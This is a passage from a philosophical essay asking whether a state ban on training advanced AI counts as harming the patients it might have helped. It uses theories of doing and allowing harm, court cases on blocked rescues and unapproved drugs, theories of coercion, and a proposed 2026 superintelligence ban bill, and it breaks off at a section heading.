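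Not every removal counts as enabling on their view. If Sue takes away a rock holding a cart in place, she releases the cart's stored energy and does harm. The same reasoning also seems to cover Schaffer's guns.

Woollard reports that Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. How much more is disputed. Suppose you could save your own limb from one runaway cart by moving a rock, but a second cart would then get past and kill somebody. Barry and Øverland call moving the rock plainly impermissible, but Woollard doesn't find this at all plain.

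None of these rules was written with an AI ban in mind, so all the table's verdicts on a ban are inferences. Except where marked, the other verdicts are the authors' own or follow directly from their rules about removing protection.

| Account | Enemy takes the net | Donor cancels the gift | State bans the training of future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Doing | Doing | Doing (inferred) |
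| Bennett | Doing | Doing | Doing (inferred) |
| Foot | Allowing | Allowing | Enabling, a form of allowing (inferred) |
| Rickless | Allowing | Allowing | Enabling, a form of allowing (inferred) |
| McMahan | Doing | Allowing | Doing, if the rule covers aid that does not yet exist (inferred) |
| Woollard | Doing (inferred) | Allowing | Unclear, since neither the state nor the patients own the system (inferred) |
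| Hanser | Preventing someone from being saved | Preventing someone from being saved | Preventing people from being saved (inferred) |
| Hall | Denying a resource | Denying a resource | Denying a resource (inferred) |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling, between doing and allowing | Enabling, between doing and allowing | Enabling, between doing and allowing (inferred) |

Quinn and Bennett support premise 2 most directly, but they have the most trouble with the village case. A weaker premise would have more support, namely that taking away help that isn't yours to withdraw is harder to justify than not helping. The enemy case seems to show this, even if the enemy doesn't strictly kill the jumper. Hanser, Barry and Øverland could all accept something like it, and it would be enough to show that a ban needs more justification than a firm's refusal. Rickless would reject it because he thinks enabling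 harm is morally equivalent to allowing it.

McMahan doubted that it could matter much whether an act counts as doing harm or allowing it. Suppose you must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. He found it hard to believe that how you act on this one occasion could matter more than the entire additional life that would be lost if the two died.

### What people say about carts and rocks

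Philosophers usually test these accounts against their own reactions. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) instead reports three studies of other people's reactions. Each study had 240 American participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and nobody took part in more than one. Each participant read one of eight short stories in which a cart injures a man called Tom, with 30 people reading each story.

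John pushes the cart, fails to stop it with a rock, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of the way. In one version of each story, John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily avoid his part in it. In the other, he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to know.

In the first study, participants had to classify the story as doing harm or allowing harm. The second study added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. In each cell below, the first figure is for the version in which John knows, and the second is for the version in which he doesn't.

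| What John does | Called it doing harm (two options) | Called it enabling harm (three options) | Average agreement that he should compensate Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.17 / 4.87 |
| Fails to stop the cart | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.27 / 2.63 |
| Removes the rock | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.87 / 2.50 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.00 / 2.60 |

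When participants had only two options, they were clearly less sure about removing the rock or blocking Tom's escape than about the other stories. Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling is a separate category, but the evidence for this is uneven. When John knowingly removed the rock, 11 people chose enabling, 10 doing and nine allowing. More than half of those who read about John's innocent push also called it enabling, although philosophers regard pushing as a standard case of doing harm. Some participants may have used "enabling" for anything John did that wasn't his fault.

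The results on compensation are more useful for premise 2. When John knew what would happen, participants thought he owed Tom about as much for removing the rock or blocking Tom's escape as for pushing the cart, and much more than for failing to stop it. When he didn't know, they treated removing and blocking like failing to stop the cart. On this evidence, people's view of enabling depends heavily on what the agent knew, so it has no fixed place halfway between doing and allowing. But the question was about what John owes afterwards, which may differ from how good a reason he needed beforehand.

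A legislature doesn't quite fit either version of John. It probably knows that some patients may die waiting for a cure, as the guilty John knows about Tom. But the guilty John could have left the rock alone without any real sacrifice, whereas legislators who ban AI usually do so because they think leaving AI alone would be very dangerous. The stories also didn't involve a rescuer. Either Tom was trying to save himself, or a rock was going to stop the cart.

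Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had earlier found that people are more likely to describe behaviour as doing harm if they think it is morally bad. This is a reason to be careful with the exchange on LessWrong. The accelerationist may have found it obvious that a ban does harm partly because they already thought it was a bad policy, and the critic's view of regulation may have had the opposite effect.

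### From a net to a cure nobody has found

In the firefighter example, the enemy takes away a net that is already below the jumper. A ban on training would instead prevent developers from building a model that might have helped to find a new drug.

For several of the accounts, this difference doesn't affect the classification. Quinn and Bennett would still say that the state acts. Barry and Øverland group preventing a barrier's creation with removing one, and Foot could presumably call both enabling. This seems reasonable, because the enemy would hardly have a better defence if he had held the firefighter back while she was unfolding the net than if he had waited until she finished. Courts have dealt with similar cases, in which officials kept rescuers from reaching people in danger.

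The difference matters more to McMahan and Woollard. McMahan asks whether aid is already in operation, but only when the agent has provided it. Woollard gives special status to a victim's own property, because we normally expect others to leave alone what we own and are using. Patients can't be using a drug that doesn't exist, and it is hard to see how they could own it, unless perhaps they had paid for its development or a developer had promised it to them. The LessWrong critic made a similar exception for research the public has already funded.

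It is also uncertain whether the banned model would have led to a useful drug. If it would not have, the ban has neither harmed any patient nor allowed one to die, just as driving the car away has nothing to do with Victor's death if the boulder is too big for any car to stop. If the model would have led to a useful drug, the earlier doubt about its success doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it. Similarly, someone who removes a net that had a one-in-ten chance of holding has done more than fail to help if the net would in fact have held.

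But the legislature will probably never find out which of these situations it was in. A successful model would only have suggested a drug, which chemists would still have had to make and doctors to test. So even on Quinn's account, opponents of a ban can say at most that it *probably* harms some patients, and their case is stronger the more likely the cure was.

The uncertainty also makes it easier to describe the patients' position in two ways. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a disease expected to kill 600. When one option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. Similarly, a ban can be described as taking a cure from patients or as meaning they never get one, and the first description sounds much worse.

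According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm replies that the right comparison is usually with what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. By that standard, the patients lose the cure if the developers would have found it. Camilla Colombo thinks the distinction between doing and allowing is a reliable guide in standard cases but less reliable in unusual or underdescribed ones. A ban on systems that nobody has built is both unusual and underdescribed.

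Ownership affects the verdict for McMahan, Woollard, Hanser and Hall, though not always in the same direction. It counts against the state that it doesn't own the model, because it can't claim to be ending its own help, as the donor can. The patients' complaint is weaker because they don't own the model either, so the state takes nothing from them that they already had. The developer's complaint doesn't have this weakness, since the state is interfering with the developer's own work.

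A ban that also shut down existing systems would be much closer to the net case. Suppose a hospital has bought a model that adjusts its patients' treatment every day, and officials delete it. The model was already helping patients, and the state neither provided nor owned it. On McMahan's account, deleting it would be doing harm. Woollard would probably agree if the hospital held the model on its patients' behalf. Most of the doubts about whether the cure would ever have come would also disappear. The comparison still assumes that the model is safe for everyone else, as a net normally is.

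## How courts have treated officials who block a rescue

In American law, someone who watches a stranger drown usually owes the family nothing, while someone who holds back the lifeguard may have to pay damages. American courts have faced questions much like the one about the jumper's net, sometimes with an official in the enemy's role. Judges had to explain why they treated blocking a rescue differently from failing to rescue, and their explanations are some evidence about premises 2 and 3. Their rulings don't settle the moral question, because judges also have to consider what a constitution permits and what they should leave to legislatures.

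Common-law countries, such as the United States, Canada and England, impose no general duty to rescue. Weinrib (1980) describes this rule in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* and argues that courts should change it. There are exceptions for special relationships, such as those between employer and employee or between a ship's master and the crew. Lawyers call inflicting harm misfeasance and failing to prevent it nonfeasance.

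Weinrib compares two people who fail to do something that would have prevented an injury: a driver who doesn't brake in time and hits a pedestrian, and a bystander who refuses to toss a rope to a drowning man. He says the difference is that the driver had already helped to create the danger, whereas the drowning man was in danger whether or not the bystander was there.

Under section 326 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that courts often follow although it doesn't bind them, someone who intentionally stops a third person from giving necessary aid is liable for the physical harm that results. Recreation Law's *Stopping a rescue when someone is willing to perform may create liability* (2011), a lawyer's blog post, describes how a New York appeals court applied this rule in 1999. A worker at an animal sanctuary had a heart attack, and a colleague trained in resuscitation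 offered to help. Their supervisor stopped her, and the worker died. The defendants argued that they had no duty to provide medical help. The court said this was no defence to a claim that they had prevented someone else from providing it, and sent the case back for trial.

Section 326 fits awkwardly with Weinrib's test. The worker's heart attack, like the danger to the drowning man, didn't depend on the supervisor, so by that test the supervisor merely failed to help. One could reply that a patient is in less danger with a trained rescuer beside her, and that the supervisor raised the danger again. Or one could say, with Hanser, that preventing someone from being saved is a separate kind of wrong. The section is compatible with either answer. It supports the practical part of premise 2, that stopping a rescuer is harder to defend than not being one, but it doesn't show that the person who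 stops the rescuer is the source of the harm.

### Joshua DeShaney and William Ross

When the defendant is a government, the victim's family often relies on the Constitution, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. The leading case on a state's failure to protect someone is the U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). Joshua DeShaney lived in Wisconsin with his father, who beat him. County social workers received repeated reports of abuse and once had the boy placed in a hospital's custody for a few days before returning him to his father. A caseworker visited the home, recorded suspicious injuries and did little else. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

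The majority held that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. It reasoned that the Due Process Clause limits what a state may do to people but doesn't require the state to protect them from each other. Joshua's father had inflicted the harm, and the officials had at most stood by. The state had neither created the danger nor made the boy more vulnerable to it. Even sending him home from the hospital had left him no worse off than if the state had never acted.

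A ban on AI development can be judged by whether it leaves patients worse off than if the state had never acted. If the developers would have found a cure, it does, so the reasoning that protected Winnebago County would not protect the legislature.

*Ross v. United States* (Wood 1990) concerns an official who made things worse by blocking a rescue. In August 1985, twelve-year-old William Ross fell from a breakwater into Lake Michigan during a festival in Waukegan, Illinois. Within ten minutes, two lifeguards, two firefighters and a police officer had arrived with rescue equipment, and two civilian scuba divers had offered their help and their boat. Then a county deputy sheriff, Gordon Johnson, arrived in a patrol boat and ordered everyone to stop. According to the family's complaint, county policy allowed only divers from the city's fire department to attempt such rescues. When the civilians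 said they would dive at their own risk, Johnson threatened to arrest them and blocked their way with his boat. The authorised divers brought William up about half an hour after he fell in, and he died the next morning.

These facts are the family's allegations. The appeals court had to accept them, and to assume that William would otherwise have lived, because it was deciding only whether the case could go ahead. It let the claims against the county and Johnson proceed but dismissed those against the city. The city's rescuers had obeyed Johnson and so failed to save William, but the city had no constitutional duty to save him. The county's alleged policy was different because it cut off private help without providing a meaningful alternative.

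In the same drowning, one government escaped liability because it only failed to rescue, while the one that stopped the rescuers did not. This is about as close as a court is likely to come to the contrast between a firm's refusal and a state's ban. The ruling also supports premise 3 a little, because Johnson used only his authority, a threat of arrest and the position of his boat, without dragging anybody out of the water, and the judges readily treated this as cutting off the rescue.

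Wood traced the principle to two earlier cases in the same court. In the first, from 1983, a police officer did not pull people from a burning car. The judges found no violation, but said the officer would have been liable if he had known there were people inside, wanted them to burn and directed traffic away so that no driver could save them. In the second, Chicago police barred striking firefighters from a fire station, and people died in a fire. That claim also failed, although the judges agreed in principle that a state can take a life by preventing others from saving it. The city presumably owned the station, which would make the police less like the enemy with the net and more like McMahan's donor, who withdraws his own money.

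### Reasons for blocking a rescue

Lake County's alleged policy was meant to keep private rescuers from getting hurt. Wood called it arbitrary to protect them at the expense of people who were already drowning. That seems too broad as a general claim, since an untrained swimmer who dives in may become a second victim. It is much more convincing in William's case, where trained people were ready to go in and the civilian divers had accepted the risk.

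The judges also asked what Johnson knew. A constitutional claim required more than carelessness, but they held that recklessness was enough, meaning that an official ignores a known and significant risk of death. Johnson knew that William had been under water for some minutes and that a person can drown in five. A later federal appeals court required more in the case of a deputy who stopped bystanders from resuscitating a man who had hanged himself. According to AELE's *Public Protection*, a digest of cases for police lawyers, that court held that even deliberate indifference would not be enough for liability.

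A legislature that bans AI after long hearings on the danger of extinction is not reckless in the way Johnson allegedly was. Even if it knows that people could die because of the ban, it has weighed their lives against others instead of ignoring the risk. This affects whether the lawmakers had a good enough reason for the ban, but it doesn't turn the ban into a failure to help.

*Ross* also suggests that someone who blocks one rescue may owe the victim another, which the philosophers' examples leave out. The judges repeated an earlier statement that a state that cuts off private aid must provide "replacement protection". If Johnson had brought equally good divers, it would have been hard to accuse the county of leaving William to drown. A government that banned the most capable AI systems could pay for narrower drug-discovery tools or increase funding for ordinary medical research. This would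 reduce what patients lose and might give the government a better answer to those who complain of a blocked rescue, but it wouldn't answer a developer who objected to being stopped.

Justice William Brennan, who dissented in *DeShaney*, thought that Wisconsin had also partly cut off private aid. State law directed every report of suspected abuse to the county department, and neighbours, doctors and police who reported their suspicions relied on the department to act. He argued that a state that cuts off private sources of help and then refuses to help "cannot wash its hands" of the result. He also warned that the starting point can decide such a case. The majority started with the county's failure to help Joshua, while Brennan started with the system the state had set up.

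If Brennan is right, a government could block a rescue without forbidding one. Suppose it put all advanced AI research into a single national laboratory, hired most available researchers and then cancelled the medical projects. On McMahan's view, the cancellation considered alone would only allow harm. But private laboratories might have helped patients if the state had not first taken over the field.

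### Terminal patients and unproven drugs

The Abigail Alliance, an organisation of terminally ill patients and their supporters, wanted drugs that, unlike the kind of help William's rescuers offered, had not yet been shown to work. It was named after Abigail Burroughs, who died of head and neck cancer in 2001 after failing to get the experimental drug Erbitux. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Erbitux for that kind of cancer in 2006 (Cato Institute, 2007). The approval shows that the drug helped some patients with her disease, but not that it would have saved her.

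Federal law generally forbids the sale of a new drug until the FDA has found it safe and effective. Phase I, the first stage of human testing, usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly examines safety. The Alliance said the whole process took nearly seven years for an average drug. It asked that patients who had run out of approved treatments have a right to buy drugs that had passed Phase I. The FDA already had programmes that gave some of these patients early access to experimental drugs, but the Alliance said they were too small and that many companies stayed out because they could not make a profit.

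A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Alliance in May 2006. As Rogers (2006) later explained for the panel, it held that the patients had a protected liberty interest and sent the case back to a lower court, where the FDA would have had to show that its policy was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The panel made the ban much harder to justify without striking it down, which is also all that the five-step argument is meant to do.

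The full court reversed the panel in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* in August 2007 by eight votes to two. Griffith (2007) wrote for the majority that the Constitution protects an unwritten right of this kind only if it is deeply rooted in the country's history and traditions. He found no such tradition of access to unproven drugs. Colonial Virginia had passed a law on dispensing drugs in 1736, and governments had kept adding rules as they became better at recognising dangers. The Alliance pointed out that federal law had required proof of effectiveness only since 1962. Griffith answered that speed limits are also recent, yet their recency does not give people a right to drive as fast as they like.

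The Alliance also argued from older legal doctrines, including self-defence and interference with rescue. Interference with rescue is essentially premise 2. A company was willing to supply a drug that might save the patient's life, and the government blocked it from doing so.

Griffith rejected the comparison because the Restatement makes a person liable for preventing aid that is *necessary*, and nobody had yet shown that these drugs were safe, let alone that they would prolong anyone's life. The dissenters, Judges Judith Rogers and Douglas Ginsburg, thought the majority had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. They argued that a patient with no approved treatment left will die unless some experimental drug works, so taking one is necessary for survival even though it may well fail. The majority replied that a drug that doesn't work can't be necessary, and that most experimental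 drugs provide no benefit. It cited an estimate that only 5% of the cancer drugs entering clinical testing are eventually approved.

The dissenters are right that a patient's only chance can be worth protecting even if it is small. Most people who have been under water for ten minutes die even if rescuers reach them, but it would be strange to tell William's mother that the deputy had therefore done nothing wrong. The majority also has a point, because the cases differ. *Ross* concerned one boy's death, and the judges could assume that the rescuers would have saved him. The Alliance wanted a rule for all future patients and all drugs past Phase I, when nobody could say which drugs would save people and which would kill them.

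Some of the untested drugs would certainly have killed people. The FDA gave the court examples of drugs that had passed Phase I and proved dangerous in larger trials. Pfizer stopped a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib, with more than 15,000 patients, because patients taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo. Another heart drug, milrinone, increased deaths by 28%. Removing the net from under a jumper helps nobody below, but withholding a batch of untested drugs may save more patients than it condemns. Premise 2 still holds, because patients who die for lack of a good drug would still have been stopped from getting it, but the state can more easily justify stopping them.

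Griffith also worried that if people had a fundamental right to try to save their own lives, as the dissent argued, the government might need a very strong reason for any action that affected the means, however remote the chance of success. The same worry applies to premise 3. Export controls on chips, visa limits for scientists and planning rules for data centres all slow down people who might one day help to cure cancer. If each of them blocks a rescue, then blocking a rescue does not distinguish a ban from these other rules. A defender of premise 3 could restrict it to laws that forbid the research itself, but would then need to explain why a visa rule that stops the same discovery is different.

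Having found no fundamental right, the majority required only that the policy be rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The policy easily passed because protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs is such a purpose. The patients therefore lost on the question of how strong the government's reason had to be, and no judge needed to decide whether the FDA would be doing harm or allowing it if a patient died. One contributor to the legal blog post *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, thought the majority plainly right about the law but found the policy itself "abhorrent". These views are consistent, because a court that declines to create a constitutional right leaves the matter to voters and legislators, who may still have strong moral reasons to change the law.

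### Jessica Flanigan and the right to try

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan makes the moral case against such laws in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). She argues that officials who ban unapproved drugs do more than let patients die, because they stop a patient from buying a drug with her own money from a willing company. If the government only declined to pay for the drug, she could still look for it elsewhere. Flanigan compares the freedom to take such drugs with the right to refuse treatment. Doctors may not force a drug on a patient, even when refusing it will kill her, because the decision concerns her own body. For the same reason, Flanigan thinks, patients should be free to take a dangerous drug that might save them.

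The patients know the drugs are risky and want to take them anyway, so pointing out the risk doesn't answer this argument. A better reply is that the ban helps to produce evidence about whether a drug works. If patients could buy a drug after Phase I, many would have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and companies would have less reason to pay for one. Doctors would then take longer to learn which drugs work, and later patients would suffer. On this view, the FDA holds some rescuers back as part of a system that lets many more people be rescued.

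The FDA said something like this to the Alliance in 2003, when it noted that some people in the cancer community wanted the agency to maintain a strong system of clinical trials. Flanigan can answer that withholding a dying patient's last chance for the sake of future patients is wrong, and that the government could certify drugs without banning uncertified ones. The first answer is strong if only a few dying patients are involved, since trials could presumably continue without them, but it weakens as more patients ask for the same exemption. The second depends on whether companies would still run expensive trials to earn a certificate they didn't need, which seems doubtful for at least some drugs.

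Congress partly adopted the Alliance's position in the Right to Try Act of 2018. A patient with a life-threatening disease who has exhausted approved treatments and can't join a clinical trial may now get a drug that has passed Phase I from a willing company without the FDA's permission. The Act lets companies refuse for any reason and protects them from being sued for refusing.

Few patients seem to have benefited. The FDA's summaries of companies' reports show only a small number of drugs supplied under the Act. The agency's older early-access programme handles well over a thousand requests a year and approves nearly all of them, so for most patients who asked, the FDA was not the main obstacle. The company had to agree first, and it may have little of the drug to spare or fear that a death outside a trial will damage the drug's reputation. The law also still limits what companies can charge.

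This history matters for premise 3 because a ban stops a rescue only if somebody would otherwise have attempted it. If a company would have refused a patient's request anyway, the patient loses nothing when the state forbids the company to grant it. Likewise, if the leading AI developers would have shelved a dangerous system anyway, a ban deprives patients only of what less cautious developers would have achieved. But a small number of users doesn't show that the old prohibition was harmless, because it could have been fatal for a patient whose request the company would have granted and the FDA would have denied.

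### How close an AI ban comes to these cases

William Ross was a particular boy whose rescuers could see where he had gone under. The Alliance's members were also particular people, with diagnoses and limited time to live, although nobody knew which of them a drug would help. The patients whom a future AI system might save are mostly unknown, which makes a lawsuit nearly impossible but weakens the moral complaint less. If a ban causes a thousand deaths, those deaths are just as real even though nobody could have named the victims beforehand. The inability to name them does, however, show how uncertain their rescue was.

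On that point, a ban on AI training is less like *Ross* than the restriction on the Alliance's drugs was. Those drugs existed, and Phase I trials had shown that people could take them under supervision. A ban on training stops the work before there is a model. If a court would not call an experimental drug necessary aid, it would be unlikely to say so of a system that nobody has built. A state order to delete a diagnostic model that a hospital already uses would be much closer to Johnson's order, especially if doctors had good evidence that the model was saving patients and the state offered nothing in its place.

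The danger also falls on different people. Waukegan's civilian divers and the Alliance's patients were willing to risk their own lives. Flanigan's case for letting patients decide depends on the drug endangering the person who takes it. A developer who trains a superintelligence may endanger people who have never agreed to the risk, and neither the patients nor the developer can consent for them.

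## What coercion adds

Deputy Johnson stopped the civilian divers at Waukegan by threatening to arrest them and by putting his boat in their way. They could have defied the threat and accepted arrest, but the boat left them much less choice. Neither method was better for William Ross than the other. But a statute works almost entirely by threats, and premise 3 is that a ban *forcibly* stops rescuers. So we need to know how a threat affects the person threatened, and whether that matters to the person waiting for help.

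### Threats, offers and locked rooms

Robert Nozick gave the best-known analysis in an essay called *Coercion* (1969). Slightly simplified, one party coerces another into not doing something when:

1. The first party threatens to bring about some consequence if the second goes ahead.
2. That consequence makes going ahead substantially less attractive than it was.
3. The first party makes the threat in order to stop the second.
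4. The second party doesn't go ahead.
5. The threat is part of the reason why not.

By this standard, a law doesn't coerce everyone it covers. A developer who defies a ban and goes to prison is punished but not coerced, because the threat didn't stop him and so condition 4 isn't met. The ban also doesn't coerce a researcher who gave up working on superintelligence years ago, because the threat isn't part of her reason for staying away from it.

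Condition 1 is harder to apply than it looks, because telling threats from offers requires a baseline. A mugger and a baker both want your money, and both attach a consequence to your refusal. Only the mugger is threatening you, because refusing him leaves you worse off than if he had never come along, while refusing the baker leaves you where you were. Nozick used the normal and expected course of events as the baseline, but "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the owner is threatening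 him.

AI licensing raises the same problem. Suppose a government bans the training of large models and then promises a licence to any firm with an adequate safety plan. Compared with the ban, this is an offer, but compared with the freedom that firms had before, it is a threat to punish anyone without a plan. If it is wrong to train such models without safeguards, the predicted course of events differs from the morally required one, and under Nozick's rule the baseline is whichever the firm prefers. That seems too favourable to the firm, because someone doing something dangerous will nearly always prefer the baseline on which nobody stops him.

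In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer relied on a moral baseline instead. He argued that a plea bargain need not be coercive, because a prosecutor with good evidence is entitled to bring the heavier charge anyway. If we apply this approach to AI, we have to decide whether the state may forbid the training before we can say whether the ban coerces anyone. An opponent who cited coercion as a reason against the ban would then be arguing in a circle. It is simpler to call any effective threat of a penalty coercive and ask separately whether it is justified, much as Hale did with property law.

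Nozick also distinguished coercing people from making them unfree. If I lure you into an escape-proof room in New York, you are not free to go to Chicago, but I haven't coerced you into staying. If I scare you out of a plan with a bluff, I have coerced you, even though nothing would have happened if you had gone ahead. A government that seizes a firm's chips restricts the firm much as the locked room restricts you. A government that passes a law it never means to enforce may still coerce every firm that believes the law will be enforced.

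### Abizadeh and Miller on border controls

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued that a democratic state must justify its coercive power to everyone subject to it. He considered border controls coercive because states threaten foreigners with arrest and deportation, and use armed guards to back up the threats. He concluded that a state owes foreigners a justification for its border controls and a say in them, as it does its citizens.

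David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls usually prevent people from doing something rather than coerce them. By his definition, coercion forces someone to do a fairly specific thing, while prevention stops him from doing one specific thing and leaves his other options open. A would-be immigrant whom the United States turns away can stay at home or try another country. Miller thinks prevention still calls for reasons, but doesn't entitle the person to a democratic say. He accepts that the distinction is less clear when the person has hardly any other options.

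Abizadeh answered that Miller had confused how many good options a person has with whether somebody else is using threats to override his will. A threat can override a person's will even if it leaves him plenty of good options. Abizadeh seems right about this. A law against one religion leaves believers free to join all the others, but it would be strange to say that the law merely prevents them from doing something rather than coerces them.

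On Miller's definition, a ban on training superintelligence would mostly be prevention rather than coercion, because a firm could still sell its existing products, build smaller models or go into another business. For Abizadeh, the threat of prison is enough to make the ban coercive. Miller's distinction may still help measure how much a ban takes from people, since a company that makes only frontier models loses more than one that makes hospital software. But they disagree about what the state owes to those it stops. Neither account gives a reason to say that the state coerces patients, because a ban on training neither threatens them nor stops them from acting.

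### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put before Congress in September 2026 relies on very ordinary threats. They introduced it on Wednesday 23 September, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill then. The release that day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

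According to Stan, the text counts a system as artificial superintelligence if it either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, used a broader definition in an earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, which could have covered a model only as good as people at many things.

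The bill also covers much more than superintelligence. It bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the text. These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and a company may not use one internally.

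Reason objects that this would outlaw systems already in use, since the sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Whether it would depends largely on how officials and courts read the list. If the objection is right, the ban on possession makes a moral difference. A laboratory that now uses a frontier model to look for drugs might have to give it up, which is closer to taking away the firefighter's net than to stopping her from making one.

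A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary sets the threshold at systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above it. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also need to submit its plans before development and get approval before any public release.

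A person who broke these rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A careful firm would then have reason to avoid even lawful work that might be mistaken for a violation, and might drop a medical project because it couldn't be sure how a court would classify the model.

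The bill has not become law. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate version (S. 5493) and the House version (H.R. 10538) were still in committee after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers. Sanders and Casar had said the bill should be a top priority if their side won, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends in early January, so they would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. Either bill would presumably need President Trump's signature, and he told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence.

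If it did pass, the Act would meet Nozick's conditions for most leading developers. Training large models is legal now, the threat of twenty years in prison would make it much less attractive, and the penalty is meant to stop them. It would not coerce everyone in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team. A supporter who would refuse to work on superintelligence anyway would lose nothing from the threat. She might welcome it, because it would also bind colleagues and rivals who would have carried on without her.

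The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. This is physical prevention, closer to Johnson's boat than to his threat.

### Two groups with different complaints

When the sponsors announced their plan, the technology think tank ITIF (2026) called it a profound mistake, partly because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs. Casar says he is also excited about them and that the bill would not pause all AI. Both remarks concern patients, but the bill penalizes only people and companies that handle forbidden systems.

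A state ban threatens a developer with prison for doing her work, and she can object to that threat even if her model would never have cured anyone. Nobody threatens the patient. His complaint, if he has one, is that he lost a treatment he would otherwise have had, so it depends entirely on whether the treatment would have come. The law that the Abigail Alliance challenged affected companies and patients in roughly the same way, because it forbade companies to *sell* unapproved drugs, and patients suffered because the companies obeyed.

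A defender of the state might argue against the patients that the legislature only passed a law, and that the developers chose to stop working when they could have disobeyed or moved abroad. On this view, the developers may be the ones who let the patients die, and the state may not be responsible for their choice.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explain in *Causation in the Law* (1959) why this fails. They think that a free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm that follows. If I carelessly leave a ladder out and a burglar chooses to use it, the burglar is the one who caused the theft. But an act done under threat, in self-defence or in performance of a legal duty isn't fully free in their sense, so it leaves the connection intact.

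The English case *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773) shows how this works. Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market, where it landed on a gingerbread seller's stall. A man named Willis picked it up and threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It landed on another stall, whose owner also threw it on, and it hit Scott in the face and put out his eye. The court held Shepherd liable, even though two other people had deliberately thrown the firework after him, because they were only trying to get rid of a danger he had created.

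A developer who stops training to avoid prison is in a position like Willis's. The same is true of a developer who doesn't fear prison but thinks she ought to obey the law, since Hart and Honoré also count acts done from legal duty as less than fully free. It would be hard for a state to blame people for the results of obeying its laws.

The principle has limits. A firm that cancels a project the law clearly permits, and uses the ban as an excuse, has made a free choice. Hart and Honoré also treat something as a cause of harm largely when it departs from the normal course of things. A ban looks like such a departure in the year it passes, but after fifty years people may see it as part of the background, as most now see the rule that a drug needs approval. Patients who die in the fiftieth year lose as much as those who die in the first, which suggests that this test reflects what we find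 worth mentioning more than what the state owes anyone.

The two cases also differ in a way that matters for premise 2. Willis threw a firework, whereas the developer only stops helping. If a nurse obeys a gunman's order not to give a diabetic patient his insulin, and the patient dies, the gunman can't defend himself by saying that the nurse withheld it. But Quinn, Foot and Hanser could still disagree about whether the gunman killed the patient, let him die or prevented someone from saving him. Hart and Honoré can show that the gunman is responsible for the death without settling which kind of responsibility he bears. The same applies to a state that prohibits development and the patients who lose a cure as a result.

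### Marvin and the market

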